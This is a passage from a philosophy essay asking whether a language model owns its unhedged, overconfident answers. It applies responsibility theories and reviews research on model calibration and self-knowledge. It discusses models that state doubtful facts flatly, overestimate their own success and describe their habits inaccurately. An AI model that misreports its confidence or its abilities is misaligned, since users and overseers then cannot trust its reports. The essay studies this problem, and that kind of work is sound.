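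A direct question about confidence might instead give the model permission to hedge. Training may have favoured definite answers so strongly that it overrode an existing tendency to hedge, and the question removes that pressure. The default would then involve a failure of reactivity, since the process recognised the doubt but did not act on it. Alternatively, the process may weigh doubt against the user's likely wish for a short answer and favour brevity. It would then have recognised the doubt and acted on its overall assessment, and any fault would lie in giving brevity too much weight.

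An instruction such as "hedge anything you aren't sure of" gives the model a new reason to hedge, which is that the user wants it to. The model may use its internal confidence to decide which answers to hedge, as a clerk told to flag late invoices uses the dates on them. This shows that doubt can guide the model in following an instruction, but not whether doubt counts as a reason to hedge without one.

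Responsibility depends partly on whether the model's doubt was outweighed or never registered. If the doubt regularly counts in favour of hedging but is usually outweighed, the default can satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's test, much as the accountant does. It can still pass if the process gives the doubt no weight in one unusual case, since regular receptivity allows for lapses. But a process that gives doubt no weight whenever nobody asks about it is not regularly receptive to doubt, even if the model answers direct questions about its doubt accurately. The argument for ownership is therefore strongest if the model was, in a sense, more at fault because its flat answer overrode a recognised reason, and weakest if the process never registered one.

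#### Telling a missed reason from an overridden one

We can often tell the two failures apart in people by asking them. The accountant, for example, may admit that he knew. A model's explanation of why it answered without hedging is weaker evidence, because the model could generate a plausible one from the conversation without access to what produced the first answer.

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations before each word, so a tester could look at the alternatives it didn't choose. Suppose that, when the model answers bare questions, the probability that it opens with a hedge is 1% when its internal confidence is 0.95 and 20% when it is 0.5. Then doubt makes the model more likely to open with a hedge, although it still usually gives a flat answer. If the probability is 1% in both cases, doubt has no effect on that choice. The tester would have to add up the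 probabilities of many different hedges, including those that come after the date, and check that unfamiliar topics alone don't explain the rise.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the default is responsive to reasons. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged wrong answers more often than right ones without being told to, though the difference could come from a crude habit of hedging on certain topics.

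### Responding to reasons without feeling them

Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that recognising a reason doesn't require a conscious mind. She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities, a division that helps separate different kinds of evidence about a model.

*Sensitivity* is the ability to identify morally relevant features of a situation. *Recognition* is the ability to treat such a feature as counting for or against an action. Semler's example is Aleks, who can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. He shows sensitivity if he picks out the injury as morally relevant and recognition if he treats it as a consideration against the quick route. The third ability is to change one's decisions accordingly, and to decide differently if the reasons are different. Semler calls this *regulative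 control*. (Fischer uses the term in a different sense.)

Probes found signs of Gemma's confidence before it answered, but they show at most that Gemma has the information it would need to be sensitive to reasons. If the user's question supplies the attention, the default lacks recognition of reasons.

Semler argues that none of the three abilities requires consciousness. People often notice moral features through feeling, but they can also notice them through descriptions and definitions. Others have objected that an agent must feel the pull of a reason to respond to it. Semler replies that if someone made a series of apparently sensible moral decisions, and we then learned that no feelings had influenced them, we wouldn't conclude that she was unresponsive to moral reasons. So the treaty model wouldn't have to feel unsure for its doubt to work as a reason.

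That removes an obstacle, but it doesn't show that any model meets the conditions. Semler's nonconscious agent has beliefs, desires and moral concepts, but Semler doesn't claim that existing AI systems have concepts. She also distinguishes responding to moral reasons from understanding them, since someone might follow a moral rulebook without seeing why its rules hold.

Her account suggests a way to test the moral part of receptivity. A tester could ask about the treaty for a pub quiz and again for a court filing where a wrong date would harm somebody, without mentioning confidence in either case. If the model hedges more for the court while its internal confidence stays the same, it is responding to something like the moral importance of the doubt, unless it hedges just as much about the capital of France when that is for a court filing. In that case, it has only learned that legal language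 calls for a cautious tone.

### Recklessness, weakness and compulsion

An ability that an agent has but doesn't use can still support blame. Michael Smith's *Rational Capacities* (2009) starts from Gary Watson's example of a woman who takes another drink. She ought not to, because it will leave her unfit to meet her obligations. If she is reckless, she thinks the drink is worth it. If she is weak, she thinks she shouldn't have it and could resist, but drinks anyway. If she is compulsive, she thinks she shouldn't have it but can't resist.

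Smith holds that someone who has a rational capacity and fails to exercise it is responsible for the failure, while someone who lacks the capacity is not. The hard part is explaining what an unexercised capacity is. The weak drinker and the compulsive drinker both judge that they shouldn't drink, and both drink anyway, so nothing in the episode seems to separate them. A natural approach is to look at similar episodes. If a drinker would have refused had the glass been slightly further away, or had she thought about the next morning a moment longer, it makes sense to say she could have refused this time.

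A reckless version of the treaty model would weigh its doubt and favour a flat answer. A weak version would judge that it should hedge but give the flat answer anyway, though it would have hedged in many similar conversations. A compulsive version would make the same judgment but could hedge only when asked. A model whose wording process ignores doubt fits none of these descriptions, because it neither weighs its doubt nor acts against a judgment that it should hedge. We can still apply Smith's principle to it by asking whether it had the capacity to take its doubt into account.

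The reply "about 50%" is poor evidence for distinguishing weakness from compulsion, because asking directly about confidence changes the situation quite a lot. Small changes that don't mention confidence would give better evidence, such as rephrasing the question about the treaty, asking it in the middle of a longer conversation or leaving room for a second sentence. If the model hedges in many of these cases, it had the ability to hedge originally and didn't use it. If it hedges in none of them and does so only when asked about its confidence, it is closer to the compulsive drinker.

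Malmgren's theory looks more favourable to the model. She holds that we are responsible for our beliefs partly because deliberation can change them directly, without any further action, and partly because we have reflective access to them. Many of our beliefs never came from deliberation, but we can reconsider them at any time. By analogy, the unhedged answer "1764" might belong to the model because the model can reconsider it. But even if we grant this, the analogy covers only that answer. Deliberating about the treaty's date settles what to say about that date, but wouldn't revise a habit of stating dates without hedging.

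### Three invented models

The theories are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. Three hypothetical models behave identically when a user asks a bare question. Each gives 100 doubtful answers, with an internal confidence of about 0.5, and 100 firm answers, with a confidence close to 1. The any-cue model hedges accurately whenever something in the conversation makes reliability important. The instruction-only model hedges accurately only when the user tells it to hedge or asks directly about confidence. When the tone-only model hedges, it softens all its answers about equally.

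| What the user writes | Any-cue model | Instruction-only model | Tone-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare question | 10 doubtful, 2 firm | 10 doubtful, 2 firm | 10 doubtful, 2 firm |
| The same question, with "this is for a court filing" | 80 doubtful, 5 firm | 10 doubtful, 2 firm | 70 doubtful, 70 firm |
| The same question, with "hedge anything you aren't sure of" | 85 doubtful, 5 firm | 85 doubtful, 5 firm | 90 doubtful, 90 firm |

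The entries show how many answers of each kind the model hedges. If the user asked "how sure are you?" about the treaty, all three models could answer "about 50%", though the tone-only model would give the same answer about Paris. So we can't tell from the treaty exchange which model we are dealing with, and the difference matters on every account.

#### An ability that other people help to create

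A defender of the instruction-only model can point out that people need prompting too. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit argue that people's ability to respond to reasons depends partly on others holding them to account. A person who expects to have to justify herself notices reasons she would otherwise miss. Telling someone "you could have done better" partly describes her ability and partly strengthens it.

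*Scaffolding Agency* (McGeer 2018) starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that we learn what responsible agency requires by studying how we hold one another responsible. McGeer asks how holding someone responsible must be related to their being fit to be held responsible for this method to work. The word "proleptic" in her subtitle indicates the kind of answer she defends, on which we treat people as having an ability partly so that they will develop it.

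On this view, the user's question is part of the normal environment in which the ability exists, so a tester shouldn't remove it as contamination. If the model hedges well whenever someone holds it to account, it may have as much of the ability as many people do.

On McGeer and Pettit's view, however, the prospect of criticism should make the agent more sensitive to the reasons, not just to the critic. The tone-only model responds only to the critic. The instruction-only model does respond to its doubts once asked, but a person who has often had to defend her claims starts to hedge before anyone objects, even when she has no audience. The prospect of a challenge doesn't make the instruction-only model hedge any better on a bare question, so it has only part of what McGeer and Pettit describe.

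In *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment* (2017), Garrath Williams suggests that practices of holding people responsible and of taking responsibility may partly constitute the abilities needed for responsibility. It would then be a mistake to measure the ability first and then decide whether to hold the agent responsible. But his view also requires the practice to affect the agent, and a single question that changes a single reply is a very limited form of such a practice.

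#### Ability that depends on the circumstances

Manuel Vargas draws a different conclusion from people's dependence on their surroundings. In *Précis of Building Better Beings*, he defends *circumstantialism*, the view that the capacities needed for responsibility depend on an agent's circumstances and are not basic features of the agent alone. So if we say that a model can hedge accurately, we also have to say in which circumstances it can.

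Experiments in social psychology suggest that small features of a situation, such as being in a hurry, affect people's conduct far more than we usually suppose. In *Situationism and Moral Responsibility* (2013), Vargas argues that such findings threaten theories based on responsiveness to reasons. Sartorio's *Situations and Responsiveness to Reasons* describes a common defense of people's responsiveness, which points to patterns in how they would behave across many possible situations, and argues that this defense has a problem. Whatever the best reply is, sensitivity to its prompt doesn't by itself make a model different in kind from people.

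Vargas's test is whether the agent would have responded to the relevant moral consideration in a suitable proportion of relevantly similar situations. For the treaty answer, similar situations would be other bare questions with small variations. All three invented models hedge only 10 of 100 doubtful answers on bare questions, so if we read "similar" narrowly, none has much capacity in those circumstances. If we count a passing mention of a court filing as a small variation, the any-cue model hedges much more often, while the instruction-only model stays at 10. The tone-only model also hedges more, but not in response to its doubt.

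The result therefore depends heavily on which situations count as similar and what proportion is suitable. Vargas sets these standards by how well a system of praise and blame would support the kind of agency it is meant to develop. This makes sense for people, who learn from blame. But it could make the test redundant, because we would first have to know whether blaming agents like the one being tested does any good, and counting similar situations would then add little. We don't know this about the treaty model, and a more accurate second reply isn't evidence that criticism has developed anything lasting.

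#### Responding often enough over time

Nicole Vincent argues that Fischer and Ravizza's notion of moderate responsiveness can't justify blame, and that we should instead ask whether a mechanism actually responds to reasons sufficiently often over a span of time. On her view, an agent gets no credit for how it would have responded in a situation that never arises.

Suppose each of the invented models gives 1,000 doubtful answers in a month, 600 to bare questions, 300 to questions that mention something important and 100 to questions with an instruction to hedge. The any-cue model hedges 385 of them (60 + 240 + 85), and the instruction-only model hedges 175 (60 + 30 + 85). The tone-only model hedges 360 (60 + 210 + 90), which makes it look almost as responsive as the any-cue model.

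The tone-only model gets that result by hedging everything, so we should subtract the rate at which each model hedges its firm answers. This leaves 35.3% for the any-cue model, 15.2% for the instruction-only model and 4.8% for the tone-only model. Vincent's account doesn't include a threshold for deciding whether 35.3% is enough.

A developer can measure the actual record from ordinary conversations, but that record also depends on what users write. If 950 of the questions were bare, 40 mentioned something important and 10 included an instruction, the any-cue model's figure would fall to 11.4%. Its process would then count as less responsive, even though the model hadn't changed and users were just explaining less often why they were asking. A tester can reduce this problem by reporting the rate separately for each kind of conversation. For the default, the relevant rate is the one for bare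 questions, which is 8% for all three models.

### Correction as a sign of commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test for artificial systems that looks at how a system's behaviour changes as its limitations change. He focuses on behaviour because he thinks we don't know how to identify the mechanisms behind a model's actions, or how to tell whether they are suitably sensitive to reasons. He is also sceptical of reading beliefs from a model's activations, because probes that seem to detect truthfulness on one task often fail on others.

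The tester first chooses a goal for the test. A strategy is *resource-rational* if it achieves the goal as well as possible given the system's constraints. Constraints are facts about the system that impede its performance. They include fixed limits on memory and passing states, such as the text a language model is currently processing. A system shows *meta-reflection* if, when its constraints change, it changes its strategy so that it still does as well as it can. Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a *normative commitment* to the goal, meaning a commitment to a standard that the system can meet or violate.

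When a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 was 7, it might apologise and agree. GPT-4 still answered 6, even though the misleading message made it harder to give the right answer. Fleig-Goldstein treats this as a sign of a limited but genuine commitment to rational norms. His example of failure is an image generator that is asked for a room without an elephant, draws an elephant, apologises, and draws another. One mistake doesn't rule out a commitment, but an inability to improve after repeated correction is strong evidence against one.

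#### Applying the test to the default

If the goal is wording that matches internal confidence, one way to add a constraint is to remove information the model needs, as *Wrong with Confidence* did with its incomplete questions. A system committed to that goal should then switch to asking for the missing information, declining to answer or hedging. The models sometimes asked or declined, but when they answered anyway, they hedged little more than usual. Their commitment to the goal by default was therefore weak at best.

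Asking "How sure are you?" works in the opposite direction, by removing whatever kept the doubt out of the wording. Fleig-Goldstein's example of two vegans shows why this might matter. Both would eat meat if they were starving on a desert island. One thinks it would be wrong and would hold out if she had more willpower. The other thinks veganism has an exception for survival, so more willpower wouldn't change what he does. The first is partly committed to a strict standard, while the second is fully committed to a looser one. If the model in the treaty example improves when a constraint is removed, it resembles the first vegan, and its unhedged answer fell short of a standard it has.

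But a model that behaves this way could also have the goal of giving users what they ask for. It would then supply a date when the user wants a date and a percentage when the user wants a percentage. Neither answer would be a failure, and switching between them would be a good adjustment. Since the tester chooses the goal, the exchange about the treaty fits a commitment to pleasing users as well as it fits one to accurate wording.

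If a user says "just give me a definite date, I can't stand maybes", a model committed to accurate wording would still briefly indicate that the date is doubtful, whereas one committed to pleasing the user would write "1764". Fleig-Goldstein allows that a system can have commitments to any end, so he could accept this as the right further test. But needing a further test means that correction on request is, by itself, weak evidence of a commitment to accurate wording.

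On this account, whether a model that passes is blameworthy for a flat answer depends on the constraint that caused the answer. Fleig-Goldstein compares three drivers who miss a change in the speed limit. One was avoiding a dangerous overtaking car, which excuses the mistake. Another was preoccupied with work, which is forgivable but deserves a ticket. A third was drunk and keeps doing it, which shows that he isn't a competent driver. The distinction depends mainly on whether the agent could reasonably improve, so the treaty model's case depends partly on who can change its default.

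The result for ownership is mixed. A model committed to accurate wording is more open to blame when it violates that commitment, so its ability to correct itself supports accountability. But because the overconfidence conflicts with the model's commitment, it weakens the case for attributability, which requires conduct to express what the agent stands for.

### Comparing the results

The table shows what each theory most plausibly implies about the unhedged answers the invented models give to bare questions. It assumes that the same process produces each model's defaults and corrections, and that the models can be responsible for something.

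| Account | Any-cue model | Instruction-only model | Tone-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Ravizza | Passes if moral reasons are among its cues | Reactive, but probably not regularly receptive | Fails on receptivity |
| Smith | Has an ability it didn't use | Probably lacks the ability without help | Lacks the ability |
| McGeer and Pettit | Has the ability | Has part of it, when someone asks | Responds to the audience, not to the doubt |
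| Vargas | Depends on how widely we draw "similar" | Has the ability only when someone asks | Lacks it everywhere |
| Vincent | Responds fairly often, if users give cues | Responds rarely | Almost never responds |
| Fleig-Goldstein | Has a limited commitment | Has a weaker one, or a commitment to obeying | Shows no commitment to accurate wording |

Fleig-Goldstein counts one system as more strongly committed than another if the constraints that defeat it are a proper subset of those that defeat the other. The lack of any cue defeats both the any-cue model and the instruction-only model, while a conversation that indicates what is at stake without giving an instruction defeats only the latter. So if both models have the same goal, the any-cue model is more strongly committed to it.

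On every account, the tone-only model's softened replies do not support the second premise. The any-cue model supports it best, but even there the evidence for responsiveness is the range of cues that work, not one successful correction. The accounts differ most on the instruction-only model. McGeer and Pettit's is the most generous to it, and Smith's is the least.

The published experiments mostly can't distinguish a model that responds to reasons from the any-cue model. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged selectively when Tao and colleagues told it to hedge, but either kind of model would do that. The missing experiment is a simple one that would vary the stakes, the user's plans or the quality of the sources, never mention confidence, and check whether the model's hedges match its doubts. GPT-5's wording improved when it had room to reason, which hints that some models need no instruction, but that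 experiment changed the amount of reasoning without giving the model different reasons to hedge.

Excusing the worst of the three models is somewhat uncomfortable. Williams raises the same difficulty for Susan Wolf's theory, which ties responsibility to the ability to recognise and act on good reasons. People with less of that ability will behave badly more often, so under the theory the people we most need to hold responsible are less responsible. This is a reason to be cautious about accepting a person's supposed inability as an excuse. Less is at stake in accepting a model's, because a user misled by the tone-only model can still complain to the company that trained it.

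## Asking whether the model has taken responsibility for its default or disowned it

Suppose the treaty model adds a sentence to its correction and says, "About 50%. I overstated that." A colleague who said this might be owning up to a mistake, or she might be distancing herself from it, as people do when they say "that wasn't like me". The difference matters for the argument's third premise, which links responsiveness to reasons with ownership. The correction suggests that the flat answer is more the model's own if the model is owning up to it, and less so if the model is disowning it.

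### What taking responsibility involves

The first reading fits naturally with Fischer and Ravizza's theory, because on their view an agent comes to own a mechanism partly by holding certain beliefs about itself. Fischer lists three conditions. The agent must see that its choices and actions have effects in the world. It must accept that it is a fair target of the *reactive attitudes*, P. F. Strawson's term for responses such as resentment, gratitude and indignation. And it must base both beliefs on the evidence in an appropriate way. People usually come to meet these conditions gradually, through moral education. A girl who breaks her brother's toy learns that her actions affect him and that he has grounds to be cross.

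Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of their 1998 book, hold that an agent's past must contain a process of taking responsibility. The agent takes responsibility for a kind of mechanism, such as her ordinary way of deciding what to do, and doesn't have to repeat the process for each action. The model writes "I overstated that" only after it has written "1764", so the admission can't have made the process behind "1764" its own. At most, the admission is a sign that the model already had the right beliefs when it answered. Those beliefs would have to come from training, because nothing in the conversation had supplied them.

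### Testing the admission against the first two conditions

A model that writes "I overstated that" describes the overstatement as something it did. The grammar alone is weak evidence that the model has taken responsibility, because the model learned to write from human text, which is full of such sentences. Choices that depend on the results the model expects from them would be better evidence.

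Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of contracts to solve programming tasks. Before each decision, the model estimated its probability of success. If it accepted, it gained $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't, so a risk-neutral model should have accepted whenever its estimate was above 50%. The models were somewhat averse to risk, but their decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates. In this setting, they treated accepting as a choice whose result depended on their own abilities, which is roughly what the first condition requires.

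But the instructions stated the stakes. When someone asks for the date of a treaty, nobody tells the model that an unhedged answer may end up in a book. A model could connect its choices with their results in the contracts but not when wording a date.

The second condition concerns blame. A model that says "I overstated that" admits a fault, whereas one that says "That date may be wrong" only corrects its answer. But an admission can be just politeness, as when someone says sorry to a stranger who has stepped on her foot. A tester could check by criticising the model unfairly, such as by saying it overstated the claim that Paris is the capital of France. A model that admits fault because it thinks it deserves the blame should reject this criticism and accept the one about the treaty. If it apologises for both, it is apologising just because it was criticised. That is a real possibility, since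 the models in Bui's code reviews lost about as much confidence when the complaint was groundless as when it was correct.

A model may also fail the second condition outright. If it answers a complaint with "I'm only a language model, so I can't be at fault," and believes this, then on Fischer and Ravizza's account it hasn't taken responsibility for anything.

### Whether the admission rests on evidence

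Experiments are most informative about the third condition, because researchers can compare a model's statements about itself with its behaviour. But these comparisons test the condition only indirectly. The beliefs that Fischer and Ravizza require are very general, and a person can know that her choices have effects without knowing how overconfident she is. Poor self-knowledge is still relevant, because if a model's statements about its own habits don't depend on those habits, its statement that it was at fault may not depend on any fault either.

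#### Describing trained tendencies

The most encouraging results come from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to behave in a particular way without telling them what the behaviour was, and found that the models could then describe it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that a model trained on examples of insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". If this extends to confidence, a model trained to state guesses as facts might be able to report that it does so.

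In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that produces such self-descriptions. They trained models to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code, changing only one layer, with an adjustment built from two lists of numbers. The risk-taking model then described itself accurately in all its test responses, and the insecure-code model did so in 85%. When they replaced the adjustment with a single fixed pattern added to the model's activations, the rate of accurate self-description stayed at 100% for risk and was between 76% and 87% for insecure code, depending on how they derived the pattern.

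A fixed pattern contains no record of what the model has chosen. One of the test questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", to be answered in one word. A pattern that pushes the model towards risk could make it answer "risk" for the same reason that it picks the risky gamble. The tendency would make that description true, but the model wouldn't have inferred it from anything.

If a model describes its own state without inferring it from its behaviour, that isn't necessarily a defect. A hungry person who says "I'm hungry" hasn't inferred it from her behaviour either, and we don't complain that she lacks evidence. But "I overstated that" compares how strongly the model worded something with how much support it had, and a general push towards confident language wouldn't be enough to make that comparison.

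The self-descriptions were also specific to one domain. When Bozoukov and colleagues took a pattern from the risk-taking model and added it in the insecure-code setting, at most 22% of the responses counted as self-aware, and the reverse transfer did worse. They suggest that models may be adopting "self-aware personas" for particular contexts. So a model's ability to describe its attitude to gambles is little reason to expect it can describe its attitude to doubtful dates. Neither experiment trained a model to be overconfident and then asked it about its overconfidence.

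#### Evidence in the conversation and evidence about the habit

Researchers disagree about whether models have *privileged access* to their own states, meaning access that an outside observer with the same behavioural data would lack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results mixed. In one experiment it describes, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' grammar judgments matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to how they would behave, though success on one task doesn't readily carry over to another.

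The treaty model doesn't need privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes a dedicated ability to inspect one's hidden states from more ordinary routes to self-knowledge, such as answering "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. The treaty model could consider whether the signing took place in 1764, find little support for the date, and notice that its earlier answer was unqualified. "I overstated that" would follow from this evidence, and the user could draw the same conclusion from it. Fischer and Ravizza require an appropriate basis, but none of their three conditions requires a private one.

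This defence covers only a single answer. To know that it *tends* to overstate things, the model needs evidence from many conversations, and it normally sees only the current one. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge by measuring how models behaved in nine evaluations, including giving in to pushback, misusing a tool and lying under pressure, and asking each model to predict its own rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

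Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the self-descriptions are generic. On this evidence, "I tend to sound surer than I should" may well be true of the model that writes it, but only as a description that fits AI models in general.

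A generic belief can still rest on evidence. Someone who reads that most drivers overrate their skill has a reason to think that she does too. People are also often wrong about what influences them, so under a strict standard few people would own their habits. But we can't tell from the generic belief whether a model has noticed its own overconfidence or only learned how people describe chatbots.

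Even strong models miss simple facts about what affects their answers. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both said that a small edit to an arithmetic problem would not change their answer, but it changed from 623 to 622.

#### Learning from success and failure

A belief based on evidence should also change when the evidence does. Barkan and colleagues' contracts are a good test of this, because each model saw the results of its earlier attempts before deciding on the next contract. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model had a 50% chance of completing each one. After eight contracts, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%.

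The models differed in how much they learned. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less confident and by the fifth contract was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, the rate that perfect self-knowledge would produce. GPT-4.1 barely changed. The Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 made much more money as they went on, mainly by declining more contracts and only slightly by getting better at telling which ones they could complete. This general caution is another form of the blanket hedge.

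On longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The one sign of useful reflection was that several Sonnet models distinguished their successes from their failures better when they looked back at the finished work. Barkan and colleagues mostly found rising confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found falling confidence, but it fell about equally on tasks the agents completed and tasks they failed. In both studies, much of the change in confidence had little to do with whether the work was going well.

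Those models are now old, but newer ones still overestimate their chances of success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer's terminal. The best calibrated, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5 9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

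These results suggest that models' beliefs about themselves respond weakly and unevenly to evidence. Most of the models in the first experiment predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve, so their estimates carried some information. For the treaty model, the third condition is easiest to meet for the judgment "I overstated that date" and hardest for "I overstate dates", which is the judgment that describes the default, since the default is a habit.

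#### Why a developer's aim isn't evidence

In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants its models to have, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated about its confidence and to take ownership of its mistakes. This does not settle whether Claude has taken responsibility for any overconfidence, because the constitution states Anthropic's aims, and a model can fall short of them.

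Training a model to accept fault gracefully makes its admissions harder to interpret. We should expect such a model to write "I overstated that" whether or not it has any well-founded belief about its own agency, so the admission is little evidence either way.

Trained beliefs can count as a model's own. Parents make children say sorry before the children understand why, and many of those children end up meaning it. The ones who mean it will later apologise for things nobody has noticed and refuse to apologise for things they didn't do. A tester can look for the same signs in a model.

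### Whether an owner needs these beliefs

Several philosophers reject Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that responsible people see themselves as fair targets of praise or blame. Andrew Eshleman objects that being responsible doesn't depend on believing that you are. Alfred Mele illustrates the point with Phil, a man who seems fully responsible by ordinary standards but who, under a philosopher's influence, no longer sees himself as a fair target of praise or blame. Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that Phil isn't responsible for what he does, but it seems odd that he could escape responsibility just by changing how he sees himself.

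Fischer admits that he isn't sure what to say about Phil, and he is willing to drop the second condition while keeping the first and third. Phil still sees that his choices affect the world, unlike a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken or an addict who believes that he can't resist his drug. Fischer says that dropping the second condition would also answer Eshleman's criticism.

Language models give a further reason to drop the second condition. If it stood, a developer could stop a model from owning its overconfidence by training it to say, and believe, that nobody can blame it, and could restore ownership by training it to apologise. The process that determines how it words its answers might be the same in both versions. Without the condition, a model can no longer avoid ownership by saying "I'm only a language model", but saying "I overstated that" also matters less, because accepting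 blame no longer contributes to ownership.

Neal Judisch goes further and denies that responsible agents have to meet the conditions, including the one about evidence. If he is right, a model's view of itself matters much less, and the findings on self-knowledge don't count against ownership. But Fischer and Ravizza introduced the conditions to explain why a mechanism that somebody installs in a person overnight isn't that person's own, so anyone who gives them up needs another explanation. Mele instead asks whether the agent's values arose in a way that bypassed its capacity to evaluate them.

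### Whether there is an "I" to take responsibility

Other objections concern whether a model can have beliefs about *itself* at all. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, find that most of the usual requirements for responsibility pose no barrier in principle to artificial systems. A machine could detect and respond to reasons, represent the consequences of its actions, and classify actions as right or wrong. They single out the requirement that an agent be aware of its actions as its own.

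Their example is Marta, who believes it is wrong to go to the cinema with COVID-19. She takes a test that changes the colour of an infected person's nose, misreads the result in bad light and goes out. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she can believe the neighbour and still not know that *she* is doing anything wrong. She lacks a first-person, or *de se*, belief, the kind she would express with "I".

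More information doesn't automatically enable a system to know which system it is. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller adapt a thought experiment by David Lewis, imagining two robots that know every impersonal fact about their surroundings, including that R2D2 is beeping and C3PO is naming events aloud. C3PO could know all this without knowing that it is C3PO. Attaching a special name or tag to the system wouldn't help, because that only adds another impersonal fact.

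This is awkward for the treaty model, because a tag is roughly all it has. Chat software marks which parts of a conversation the model wrote, and the model can use those marks to apply "I" correctly. Tsui found that models miss errors in their own output but catch them in other people's work, which shows that such labels affect how models behave. But the "I" in "I overstated that" may still do no more than refer to whoever wrote the marked text.

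Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave open whether an artificial system could have first-person beliefs, because no theory of such beliefs is well established. Some philosophers explain them through conscious experience. Sebastián's own work ties them to the way living things maintain themselves. A machine might in principle do this too, though a chatbot is not an obvious example. A few philosophers deny that first-person belief is a special kind of belief, and if they are right, the obstacle disappears. The objection is a good reason not to take a model's use of "I" at face value, but it doesn't show that no model could meet the requirement.

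#### Outputs and commitments

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rejects the possibility more firmly. He argues that responsibility requires an agent with commitments, and that having commitments requires states that mean something *to the agent* and an ability to take its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. Their outputs, he says, are not "owned as commitments", and picking words at random from a learned distribution is not a way of choosing what to commit to. On his view, a model that says "I overstated that" has produced another output and has not taken back the first.

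Keshet considers the reply that the right functional organisation would be enough for commitment. He answers that matching inputs to outputs in the right way doesn't make a system's states meaningful for it. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller take the opposite view of meaning, pointing out that most current theories explain representation by the causal or functional relations between inner states and the world, and that theorists who accept these theories are generally willing to say that artificial systems have representations. Keshet needs those theories to be wrong, or at least incomplete, and his short paper supports this mainly with older arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad.

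His description of training is also too narrow. He writes that models learn by predicting the next word of existing text, and that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the first stage, but developers then have the model generate its own answers and adjust its weights according to how those answers score. An argument from how models learn therefore has to account for a process that reinforces some of the model's own conduct and discourages the rest, even though that process doesn't prove that models have commitments.

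Even if statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour, the model may still act for reasons, just as a person can decide for reasons even though the decision can be described in terms of neurons.

Keshet's best evidence is the behaviour of models, which may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. The treaty model is open to the same complaint, since it admits overstating its confidence in the date and states the date without hedging again the next day. But part of this can be tested within a single conversation. After the model writes "I overstated that", the tester can ask for the dates of ten other obscure treaties and ten famous battles, without mentioning confidence again. If the model hedges only the doubtful dates, the admission has worked something like a commitment for that conversation.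 If it goes straight back to stating doubtful dates without hedging, Keshet's description fits well.

### When a correction disowns the habit

The question so far has been whether saying "I overstated that" is enough to count as taking responsibility. On some theories, the more sincere this correction is, the less the overconfidence is the model's own.

Frankfurt's account depends on how an agent's desires relate to one another. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A *second-order volition* is a desire about which first-order desire should move one to act. The unwilling addict has a second-order volition not to be moved by his craving, but it moves him anyway. Suppose the treaty model prefers its doubts to govern its wording, but habitually gives flat answers unless asked about those doubts. Then the habit is roughly like the addict's craving, and a sincere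 correction shows that the model opposes it.

Not every opinion about one's desires counts as taking responsibility for them or disowning them. Frankfurt describes a psychotherapist who wants to feel a craving for narcotics to understand his patient, but doesn't want to act on it. Similarly, a model could write a good essay praising intellectual humility without preferring that humility control its own answers.

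Watson raised a problem for this account in 1975. If a person can be alienated from her first-order desires, she can also be alienated from her second-order ones, so it is unclear why the second-order ones should count as more her own. In the treaty exchange, after the model says "I overstated that", the user might ask, "Did you really? You were only asked for a date." The model might well reply that, on reflection, a short answer was reasonable. A third question could bring the doubt back. A reply does not become the model's real position just by coming later or being about an earlier answer.

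In the same period, Watson replaced levels of desire with a distinction between what a person values and what moves them. A squash player who is losing badly may feel an urge to hit his opponent in the face with the racket. The urge is foreign to him because he sees no value at all in acting on it, not even a value that other considerations outweigh. On this view, the flat default is alien to the model if it conflicts with a value the model places on accurate wording.

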